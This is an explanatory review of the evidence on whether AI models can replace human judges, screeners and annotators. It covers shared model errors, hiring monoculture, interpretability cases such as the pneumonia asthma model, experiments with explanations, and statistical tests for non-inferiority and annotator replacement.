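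Forecasts seem to show even stronger overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro describes the three models as in effect one forecaster with some random variation. Earlier research cited by Spiro puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

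I think this comparison exaggerates the difference. Spiro calculates an error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the forecast. Two forecasters who always say 50% will have perfectly correlated errors, because they make the same error on every question. Part of the correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted, and the human figure may come from tasks with more predictable outcomes. Still, the human crowd did much better than the models on the same questions, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model.

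### Panels of model judges

When models grade or label text, researchers often let several of them vote. They can estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

Effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, every vote counts in full. If *r* is 0.4, even an unlimited number of judges counts as only 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 independent votes.

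Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On three sets of 1,000 items, the panel was worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. When all nine agreed on an item in the first set, they were wrong 9% of the time, although nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

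Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators are 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators. A mistake that most people share is marked correct, so only their less widely shared mistakes count as errors.

Shared errors also distort the grades that a model gives other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrates more accurate models, because it can't recognise right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

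Excluding a judge's own answers doesn't solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges work without an answer key to mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them by CAPA, and this held after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A company that replaces its human graders with one model could therefore select products that share the grader's mistakes.

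### Rejection by every employer

A job applicant normally gets several chances because employers differ. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, could take those chances away.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank the same applicants for the same kind of job. Each firm interviewed the top quarter. If the firms chose at random and independently, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model that gave them the same ranking, 75% would get none.

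These figures don't show how many rejections were mistakes, since twenty perfect judges would all reject the same 75% of applicants. Being rejected everywhere is unjust only if the applicant was good enough for at least one of the jobs.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose models score people on how they play online games. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If every position had rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, again more than chance would produce.

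For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues re-analysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. They found that the share of applicants rejected everywhere was what independent decisions would produce, and they suggest that relying on a single vendor may explain the difference. But the experimenters had designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unconnected employers would reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. Their data show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from the vendor and how much from real differences between applicants.

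The exclusion wasn't absolute either. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Applying more widely would therefore help, but by their estimate an applicant would need 25 applications to cut the chance of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### Who gains from uniform screening?

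Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that much of the worry about exclusion is mistaken. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share a ranking, though a shared ranking changes which ten. Employers who share a ranking still fill all their jobs, because once the first has hired its favourite, the next hires the runner-up.

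A shared model can also benefit the applicants who succeed. When all the firms rank applicants the same way, they want the same people, who can then choose among the offers. Kim and colleagues tested this with 60 applicants and 30 firms that had one job each. Applicants who found a job got one higher on their own list of preferences when all the firms used the same model than when the firms chose differently.

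Uniform screening also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. This helps people who don't have time to send dozens of applications.

The firms did less well. Among the markets that used language models, the best applicants were least likely to be hired when all the firms used the same model. They were most likely to be hired when each firm used one of the latest models. These models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

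Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers works when places are limited and someone will fill them, but not in medicine, where missing a tumour in one patient doesn't lead to a diagnosis for another. Even in hiring, the harm could fall on the same people every year while the number of jobless people stays fixed. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm will take account of new qualifications and experience, and that varied algorithms can also leave the same person jobless repeatedly. That reply is good for someone who lacks a qualification, but much weaker for someone whom the shared model marks down for an accent or a disability.

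### When is uniformity worth the risk?

Variation between people is a kind of unfairness. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram, and sensitivity ranged from 62% to 77% depending on who one of them was. A woman's chance of having her cancer found therefore depended partly on who read her mammogram. A single model would apply the same standard to every mammogram.

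The five reviewers in the opening example gave every fault five chances of being caught, which a single model would not. But where people work alone, replacing them with an equally accurate model does not increase errors on average. Using a single model is therefore most attractive for decisions that one person now makes alone, and most dangerous where second opinions or repeat applications act as a safeguard.

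Shared failure also matters when many errors at once do more harm than the same number spread out. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance on any day of a fault that stops it reading scans. If the faults are independent, an average of one hospital fails each day, and its neighbours can take the patients. If all 100 run the same software and fail together, the average is still one failure a day, but the failures all fall on about one day in 100, when there is nowhere to send patients.

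In return, an organisation can correct every copy of a model at once, while it has to retrain people one by one. But an update can also spread a fault, as Waymo's did with the school buses. An organisation that relies on one model should try each update on a small share of cases first, so that it keeps some variety while it checks for new errors.

Leaving improvement to competing vendors may not help the people whom every model fails. From 2020 to 2022, Toups and colleagues tracked commercial systems that recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. When a system improved, cases that all its competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of its improvement. One Amazon system started getting 78 of these cases right and 78 others wrong, so the number that every system got wrong didn't fall.

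Hedden and Raghavan suggest that bias may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm determines the outcomes. The pymetrics data support this only in part, because a single model makes bias easier to check for, but someone still has to check in enough detail. Bommasani and colleagues could examine 1,746 positions because the records were all in one place. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual American test for discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues separately checked each position with enough applicants, 10.6% of those positions failed the test for Black applicants. An earlier analysis by the company's own researchers had used the overall figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

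### Can several models or some human decisions restore independence?

Using several models restores some independence, but much less than their number suggests. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Changing the family therefore helps more than rewording the prompt, but all 21 combinations together were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

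A panel can still outperform every one of its members, as in *SynthAVE*. But in Kohli's tests, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel, in one case by 6.5 percentage points, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one that duplicates them. An organisation should therefore choose models by measuring how much their errors overlap on its own cases, rather than assuming that models from different brands make different errors.

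An easier test, which uses ordinary writing, may help with that choice. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' responses together, which it does better when the responses share patterns. After removing the part due to how often each character appears, they compared the result with the models' wrong answers on ten separate tests. Pairs with fewer shared patterns tended to share fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.22 after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning alone didn't predict shared failure. The correlation is too weak to certify that two models are independent, but the measure could help narrow down which pairs to test.

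*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found that adding people to a mixed group of people and models brought useful diversity, while adding models mostly brought redundancy. The people need to judge separately, since reviewers who see a model's answer first often adopt its mistakes. But help from a model doesn't always make people more alike, since in *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors with one another than those who had none.

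When people choose to consult the same model, their judgements could also become less independent. Spiro looked for this in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. After accounting for movement towards the truth, Spiro didn't detect the human crowd's forecasts moving towards the models' answers. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out an effect of that size.

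Human decisions are also valuable because people try options that the model would never choose. Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of this experimentation perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. If employers share a system that always picks the candidates who look best on current evidence, nobody hires the people it underrates, so employers may never discover the mistake. With separate systems, such a person is more likely to get a chance by accident.

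An employer can create those chances deliberately by interviewing some of the applicants the model rejects, chosen at random. If 20 employers used the same model and each interviewed a random 5% of its rejected applicants, an applicant rejected by the model at all 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.95²⁰). An employer that already interviews the top quarter of applicants would conduct 15% more interviews. The interviewers shouldn't see the model's score, and the employer would have to hire some of these applicants to find out whether the model had been wrong about them.

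## Does knowing how a model works add to knowing where it errs?

An organisation can measure Ω, gaps between groups and shared errors using only a model's answers and the correct ones, without knowing how the model works. Many researchers think serious decisions require more than these measurements. They call a model interpretable if people can follow how it reaches its answers, and a black box if they can't, because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret.

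### Test results or understanding?

One side of the debate compares models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. They rely on both because of the results. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, rejecting an accurate model because nobody understands it will harm patients.

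Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. People with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually learn to trust the device.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues instead that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can inspect, such as a short list of rules. She denies that this generally makes predictions less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from more than 130 factors. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts it equally well. If each of 130 entries in a COMPAS questionnaire has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73%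 of questionnaires will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

An inspectable model also makes it easier to see what its score leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to take that into account themselves. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already reflects the crime's seriousness.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. She says that some forms of interpretability are possible for images too, but image models are much harder to read, and one of the X-ray models discussed below has almost seven million adjustable numbers. Simple kinds of model aren't always easy to read either. Lipton notes that a linear model, which multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results, can be harder to follow than a small neural network if it has enough inputs. The weights can also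 be misleading, since vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

Lipton writes that if trust meant only confidence in a model's accuracy, interpretability "would serve no purpose". People ask for interpretability when they care about something that the accuracy score doesn't capture. The case for it therefore depends on whether models have serious faults that tests miss, and this is what the two sides would have to disagree about.

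### The pneumonia model

The best-known fault of this kind is in the pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which rated patients with asthma as lower risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s research project that the model came from. The project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, and the asthma pattern was one of them.

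The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Suppose 5% of them die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The hospital's records show only the 5% rate, so a model that predicts 5% will do well on test data from those records and one that predicts 20% will do badly. But if the hospital relies on the first model and sends these patients home, 20% of them will die.

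More test data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the prediction was correct under existing treatment. The mistake was using it to change the treatment. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that such a model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method, had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers still rejected the neural networks. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting.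 For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

The simpler model chosen over the neural network was less accurate, and it too would send some of the wrong patients home. Nobody knows whether the neural network's hidden faults would have harmed more people than the simpler model's extra errors.

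Caruana and colleagues later showed that the choice was partly avoidable. They trained a readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It works in three steps:

1. For each fact about the patient, such as age, a curve gives a number of points. Positive points raise the risk and negative points lower it.
2. For ten pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, a chart gives further points for the combination.
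3. The model adds all the points to a baseline and converts the total, *t*, into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*t*)).

A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds about 0.35 points, which raises the risk to 14%, and being under 50 subtracts about 0.25, which lowers it to 8%. The model's AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the less readable methods tested. In the original project, neural networks had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, so the readable model was roughly as good as the neural networks.

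The model had learned the asthma pattern as well, but a doctor could see the asthma term and delete it or change the points assigned to it. Reading the other curves revealed two more suspicious patterns, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

### Was reading the model necessary?

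A defender of testing could answer that the asthma fault came from asking the wrong question of the data. If the records had included each patient's treatment, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. This is a good reason to collect better data, but hospitals often have to use the records they have, and withholding care from patients to fill the gaps would be unethical.

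Shen's position suggests a better answer. Anyone who can run a model at will can enter the same patient with and without asthma and compare the scores. This test would have exposed the pattern in the neural network without anyone examining its inner workings. The researchers could have checked all 46 facts recorded about each patient this way in an afternoon.

But checking single facts can miss a fault that depends on a combination, and 46 facts make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. An X-ray has no list of facts to switch on and off. Changing the inputs, like reading the model, shows only what the model does, so someone with medical knowledge still has to notice that the result is dangerous. With either method, an expert can spot a pattern that looks wrong but may miss a false one that looks plausible.

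Reading through a model's terms becomes less practical as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by importance. This is sensible, but a dangerous pattern about a rare condition could end up near the bottom of the list.

They also warn against assuming that the curves show causes. Adding or removing a fact and retraining the model would change some of the other curves. Deleting the asthma term therefore stops the model from lowering the score because of asthma, but it doesn't show how likely patients with asthma are to die without intensive care. A doctor has to supply that from other knowledge.

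### Clues about the hospital or scanner

Some faults are easier to find by testing than by reading. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH images did. They then tested the network on new images from both places and on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana:

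| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The first figure is higher than the others because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. A program that ignored the X-ray and gave every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient would have an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. Knowing whether a patient came from Mount Sinai or NIH doesn't help a program rank patients within either hospital or in the Indiana data.

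A test at a new site can therefore expose a misleading clue even if nobody knows what the clue is. The clue predicts the disease only where the training data came from, so accuracy falls when the model is used elsewhere. In this case, measuring accuracy at each hospital separately would also have revealed the problem. The network did no worse in Indiana than at either original hospital, so the fall from 0.931 mostly shows that the combined figure was inflated.

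A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network may have learned less about the disease because the hospital was such a good clue. However, the size of the fall in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 images there had pneumonia.

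Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer, showed that it relied partly on a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient. But most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital, so covering the marker wouldn't have solved the problem.

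The same problem can arise when a model is used at only one hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images.

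Models for detecting COVID-19 had a similar weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Models trained on images from a single region also did much worse elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such images to contain fewer misleading clues.

Testing a model at new hospitals won't reveal that it relies on a clue found at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A model that looks for the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need a diagnosis. The asthma pattern could also go unnoticed if other hospitals sent these patients to intensive care too. To find faults like these, someone has to either inspect how the model works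 or suspect the clue and test the model on cases without it.

### Can users tell the right answers from the wrong ones?

Developers and auditors are responsible for finding faults before a model goes into use, but the people who work with the model need to know when to believe it. An explanation is valuable by the standard of *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* if it reveals what distinguishes the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

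Suppose a model decides whether to grant loans, and half of the applicants are employees and half are self-employed. Its decisions are correct for 90% of the employees and 10% of the self-employed, so its overall accuracy is 50%. A loan officer who knows only the overall accuracy should ignore the model, but one who knows the accuracy for each group can accept its decisions for employees, reverse them for the self-employed, and be right 90% of the time.

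A loan officer can learn that a model fails on self-employed applicants without knowing why. An evaluation that reports error rates separately for each group of applicants would show this, and so would a confidence score that was reliably lower for the self-employed. Explanations of how the model works add something when they expose a pattern that nobody has measured, or when they help a user judge a single case.

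Rudin doubts that post-hoc explanations, which describe a model's output after the fact, can do this reliably. Many of them are simpler models that approximate the original. If the approximation agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%. A model that errs on 5% of cases could make all its errors within that 10%, so the explanation might fail in the cases where users need it.

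An approximation can also match a model's answers while using different facts. ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Her objection applies to the claim about how COMPAS works, but not to the difference in false-positive rates, which ProPublica could measure from the scores and later arrests alone.

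Another weakness of heat maps is that they show which parts of an image a model uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost the same for one photograph of a dog. Someone who saw only the husky map might conclude that the model had recognised the dog for good reasons.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a black box, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. That may be right, but testing it requires experiments with people using the explanations. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a finding that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of explanation methods for whether people understand them.

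### What experiments with explanations need to measure

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone to catch errors. In the earlier example of disjoint errors, a person alone was right on 80 of 1,000 decisions and the model alone on 100. A supervisor who chose correctly in 70% of both kinds of disagreement got 946 decisions right. Suppose an explanation simply makes the model more persuasive, so that the supervisor sides with it ten percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong:

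| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors corrected (of 80) | 56 | 48 |
| Correct model answers accepted (of 100) | 70 | 80 |
| All decisions right (of 1,000) | 946 | 948 |

Accuracy rises slightly, but the supervisor lets through 32 errors that they could have corrected, instead of 24. If those errors are the dangerous ones, the explanation has made things worse. An experiment should therefore report separately how often people accept the model's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones, as Shi and colleagues did for their raters.

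*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments in which explanations did not improve people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept a model's advice but no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations beyond the model's stated confidence had no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate. Neither result rules out that a better explanation would help.

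People may also trust an explanation because it resembles their own thinking. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which dermatologists trusted a melanoma model more when its explanations overlapped with their own. Such overlap would be a good guide if the dermatologists were right, but when a doctor and a model share a misconception, a familiar explanation will make the error harder to catch.

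Keswani and colleagues cite research by Barez and colleagues (2025), who found that the reasoning a language model writes out often differs from the computation that produced its answer. So even if a reviewer finds no mistake in the text, the model may have relied on something that the text leaves out.

Examining a model's internal data avoids this problem, but finding information there, as Yang and colleagues did with patients' race, doesn't prove that the model uses it. Zech and colleagues showed how to test whether a model uses a suspected clue. They varied pneumonia rates to change how useful the clue was, then measured the effect on the model's performance.

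### An experiment on parole decisions

Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, which warned people that a model might be biased. They asked 48 Americans, half Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. The researchers built the profiles from real criminal records but changed them so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation from an AI system, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. The order varied between participants.

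| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap that chance alone would produce | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

These figures are weak evidence that the charts reduced bias. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, because the gap fell by more than half. But they measured each participant's gap as an absolute difference, which is never below zero, so random mistakes always add to it, and add most when there are few decisions. The last row gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, and the measured gaps are close to it or below it. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal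 numbers of decisions, but an experiment with equal numbers would be far more convincing.

They also report that the average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45.3% without AI to 62.8% with the charts. The first figure is puzzling because half of the candidates had reoffended, so if 60% of all decisions were right, more than half of all denials must have been right. The average across participants can still be lower if some denied parole only once or twice, which is likely with eight decisions each. The unequal numbers could explain part of this improvement as well.

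The charts couldn't have helped participants find wrong recommendations, whatever they did for fairness, because the researchers invented both the recommendations and the charts and arranged them so that neither gave any information about who would reoffend. Participants agreed with the AI on 58.9% of decisions without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The charts also made the system harder to use, lowering its usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

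### Do people want a model that thinks like them?

People may value understanding for its own sake. Keswani and colleagues recruited 150 Americans online and described three equally accurate kinds of AI to them. The first couldn't explain its answers. The other two explained theirs accurately, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the other reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. A clear majority preferred the human-like system in five of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail, military targeting and the allocation of medical resources. The system with unfamiliar reasoning was more popular for finding software faults and flagging credit card fraud.

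The wording probably favoured the human-like system, since few people would object to "thoughtful" and "informed", while the other system's description included the word "foreign". The survey did not measure whether human-like reasoning helps people notice errors. Its assumption that the systems were equally accurate also removes the hardest part of the choice. In questions about driverless cars and kidney transplants, most participants considered high accuracy essential, while just over a quarter considered it essential that the system decide as they would.

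Preferring a model that reasons like its supervisor could also weaken supervision, because the model may share the supervisor's mistakes. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a different approach can detect errors that people miss. An organisation that plans to keep people involved in the decision might do better with a model whose reasoning is unfamiliar but clearly explained.

### Matching the evidence to the question

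Each kind of evidence can answer some questions about a model and has its own blind spot:

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | How often does the model err under existing conditions? | Patterns that existing treatment created |
| Test at new sites | Does its accuracy depend on local clues? | Clues that every site shares |
| Changing one input at a time | Does a suspected clue affect the answer? | Clues that nobody suspects |
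| Reading an interpretable model | Which patterns does it rely on? | False patterns that look plausible |
| Post-hoc explanation | Where might a fault lie? | Whatever the explanation leaves out |
| Experiment with users | Do explanations help people to catch errors? | Effects on other users and tasks |
| Survey | Will people accept the model? | Whether it is right |

How much an organisation needs from the lower rows depends on the model's role. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act alone, but not against every medical model that lacks an explanation. The pneumonia model supports this distinction. A doctor who knew that its scores held only for patients given the usual treatment could still admit a patient with asthma, while an automatic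 system would have sent the patient home.

Understanding a model can also justify a change that lowers its test score. If a doctor corrects the asthma term, the pneumonia model will predict the deaths in the old records slightly less accurately, because patients with asthma did survive more often in those records. A hospital that chose between the two versions by test score alone would pick the uncorrected one, even though it is dangerous.

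## What do tests, audits and laws ask before a model replaces people?

Few models beat people in every respect, and even a better model can look slightly worse in a test by chance. Anyone testing a model as a replacement therefore has to decide how much worse than people it may perform. Statisticians can't calculate this limit, though they can measure the difference in performance.

### Non-inferiority tests and their margins

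An ordinary significance test is a poor guide to replacement. If a small study finds no significant difference between a model and people, the study may simply have been too small to find one. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the model:

1. Researchers fix a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept.
2. They estimate the difference between the model and people, with a confidence interval.
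3. The model passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

A small study produces a wide interval, so the model will usually fail. An equivalence test is stricter because the interval must stay within the margin in both directions, so a model that was much better than people would fail it.

The result of the MASAI breast screening trial depended on its margin. AI support passed with a margin of 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was lower with AI, but the confidence interval extended to an 18% increase, so the same data would have failed with a margin of 15%. At the standard group's rate, a 20% rise means about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Doctors, patients and health services could reasonably disagree about whether to accept the possibility of such a rise in return for less reading work.

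A margin that looks small can also be large relative to current practice. The British study of Google's mammography system used a five-point margin for specificity, which would allow 50 more recalls per 1,000 healthy women. The screening services recalled only 40 of every 1,000 women in total.

Stricter margins require larger studies. If people and a model both err on 10% of cases, researchers need about 2,800 cases each for the people and the model to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the model is less than two percentage points worse. For a margin of one point they need about 11,100 each, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. They need fewer if people and the model judge the same cases and their errors overlap. The cost of a study doesn't determine how much harm patients should accept, though an organisation may be tempted to choose the margin it can afford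 to test.

Margins can also add up. If each new model passes when its accuracy is less than two points below the last one's, accuracy could fall by almost ten points over five replacements without any model failing. Comparing every new version with the original human performance prevents this.

Passing a non-inferiority test on accuracy doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong. The test would treat the earlier examples of nested and disjoint errors alike, because the model's accuracy was the same in both.

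### Does the model agree with people as well as they agree with each other?

When people label text for research, there is often no later fact that could show who was right. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing a language model with each human annotator by how well they agree with the others. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It works like this:

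1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the absent annotator's label does.
3. Count the items on which the model matches them at least as well as the person, and the items on which the person matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin.
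5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The recommended margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that an annotator matches the others better than the model does on 16 of 100 items, the model does better on 10, and they tie on 74. The model is six points behind. It beats this annotator with the margin for experts but not with the margin for crowd workers.

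Calderon and colleagues let a model fall short by a larger margin when it replaces experts, because experts are expensive and hard to recruit. But people often hire experts because mistakes would be serious, which is a reason for a smaller margin. The larger margin makes sense if the price of a label is the only concern. Calderon and colleagues do advise researchers to consider how serious mistakes would be, and they accept any margin that researchers can justify.

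In the paper's experiments, the results depended largely on the margin. With margins below 0.05, every model failed on nearly every dataset, and with margins above 0.3, nearly every model passed. At the recommended margins, at least one of the six models passed on nine of the ten datasets with some choice of prompt. The models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the pass rates are out of date, but the differences between tasks are more informative. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, a difference that a single result for the whole dataset would not have shown.

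A model can also pass the test by always giving the most common answer. In a dataset of machine-written summaries, experts gave 89% the top mark for factual consistency. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model which always gave the top mark would pass, because it would tie with people on most items. It would also miss every inconsistent summary, like the program that answers "no melanoma" for everybody. They suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels, which would expose such a model.

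A deeper limit of the test is that, when labels are categories, a model gets the highest possible score by always giving the majority's answer, as the paper proves. If one careful annotator notices a threat that the others miss, the model scores higher by giving the others' answer.

### Swapping one label per item

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the model with individual annotators, so each of them has to label enough of the items. In many projects, hundreds of people label a few items each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, offer a version that doesn't need to know who gave which label:

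1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw three human labels.
3. Make a copy of this panel and replace one label, chosen at random, with the model's.
4. Calculate how well the labels agree in each set of panels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
5. Repeat this many times. The model passes if agreement in the mixed panels, plus the margin, is higher than in the human panels in at least 95% of the repeats.

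By default, disagreement (1 minus the agreement score) may rise by 10%. If people agree at 0.90, the margin is 0.01, so the mixed panels have to stay above 0.89. If people agree at 0.20, the margin is 0.08, so the mixed panels have to stay above 0.12. The test is therefore more lenient where people don't see a clear answer.

The 10% limit applies to the whole panel, and one of the three pairs of labels in each mixed panel still comes from two people. Under the paper's formulas, the model may therefore disagree with a person up to 15% more often than two people disagree with each other, if it uses each label as often as they do.

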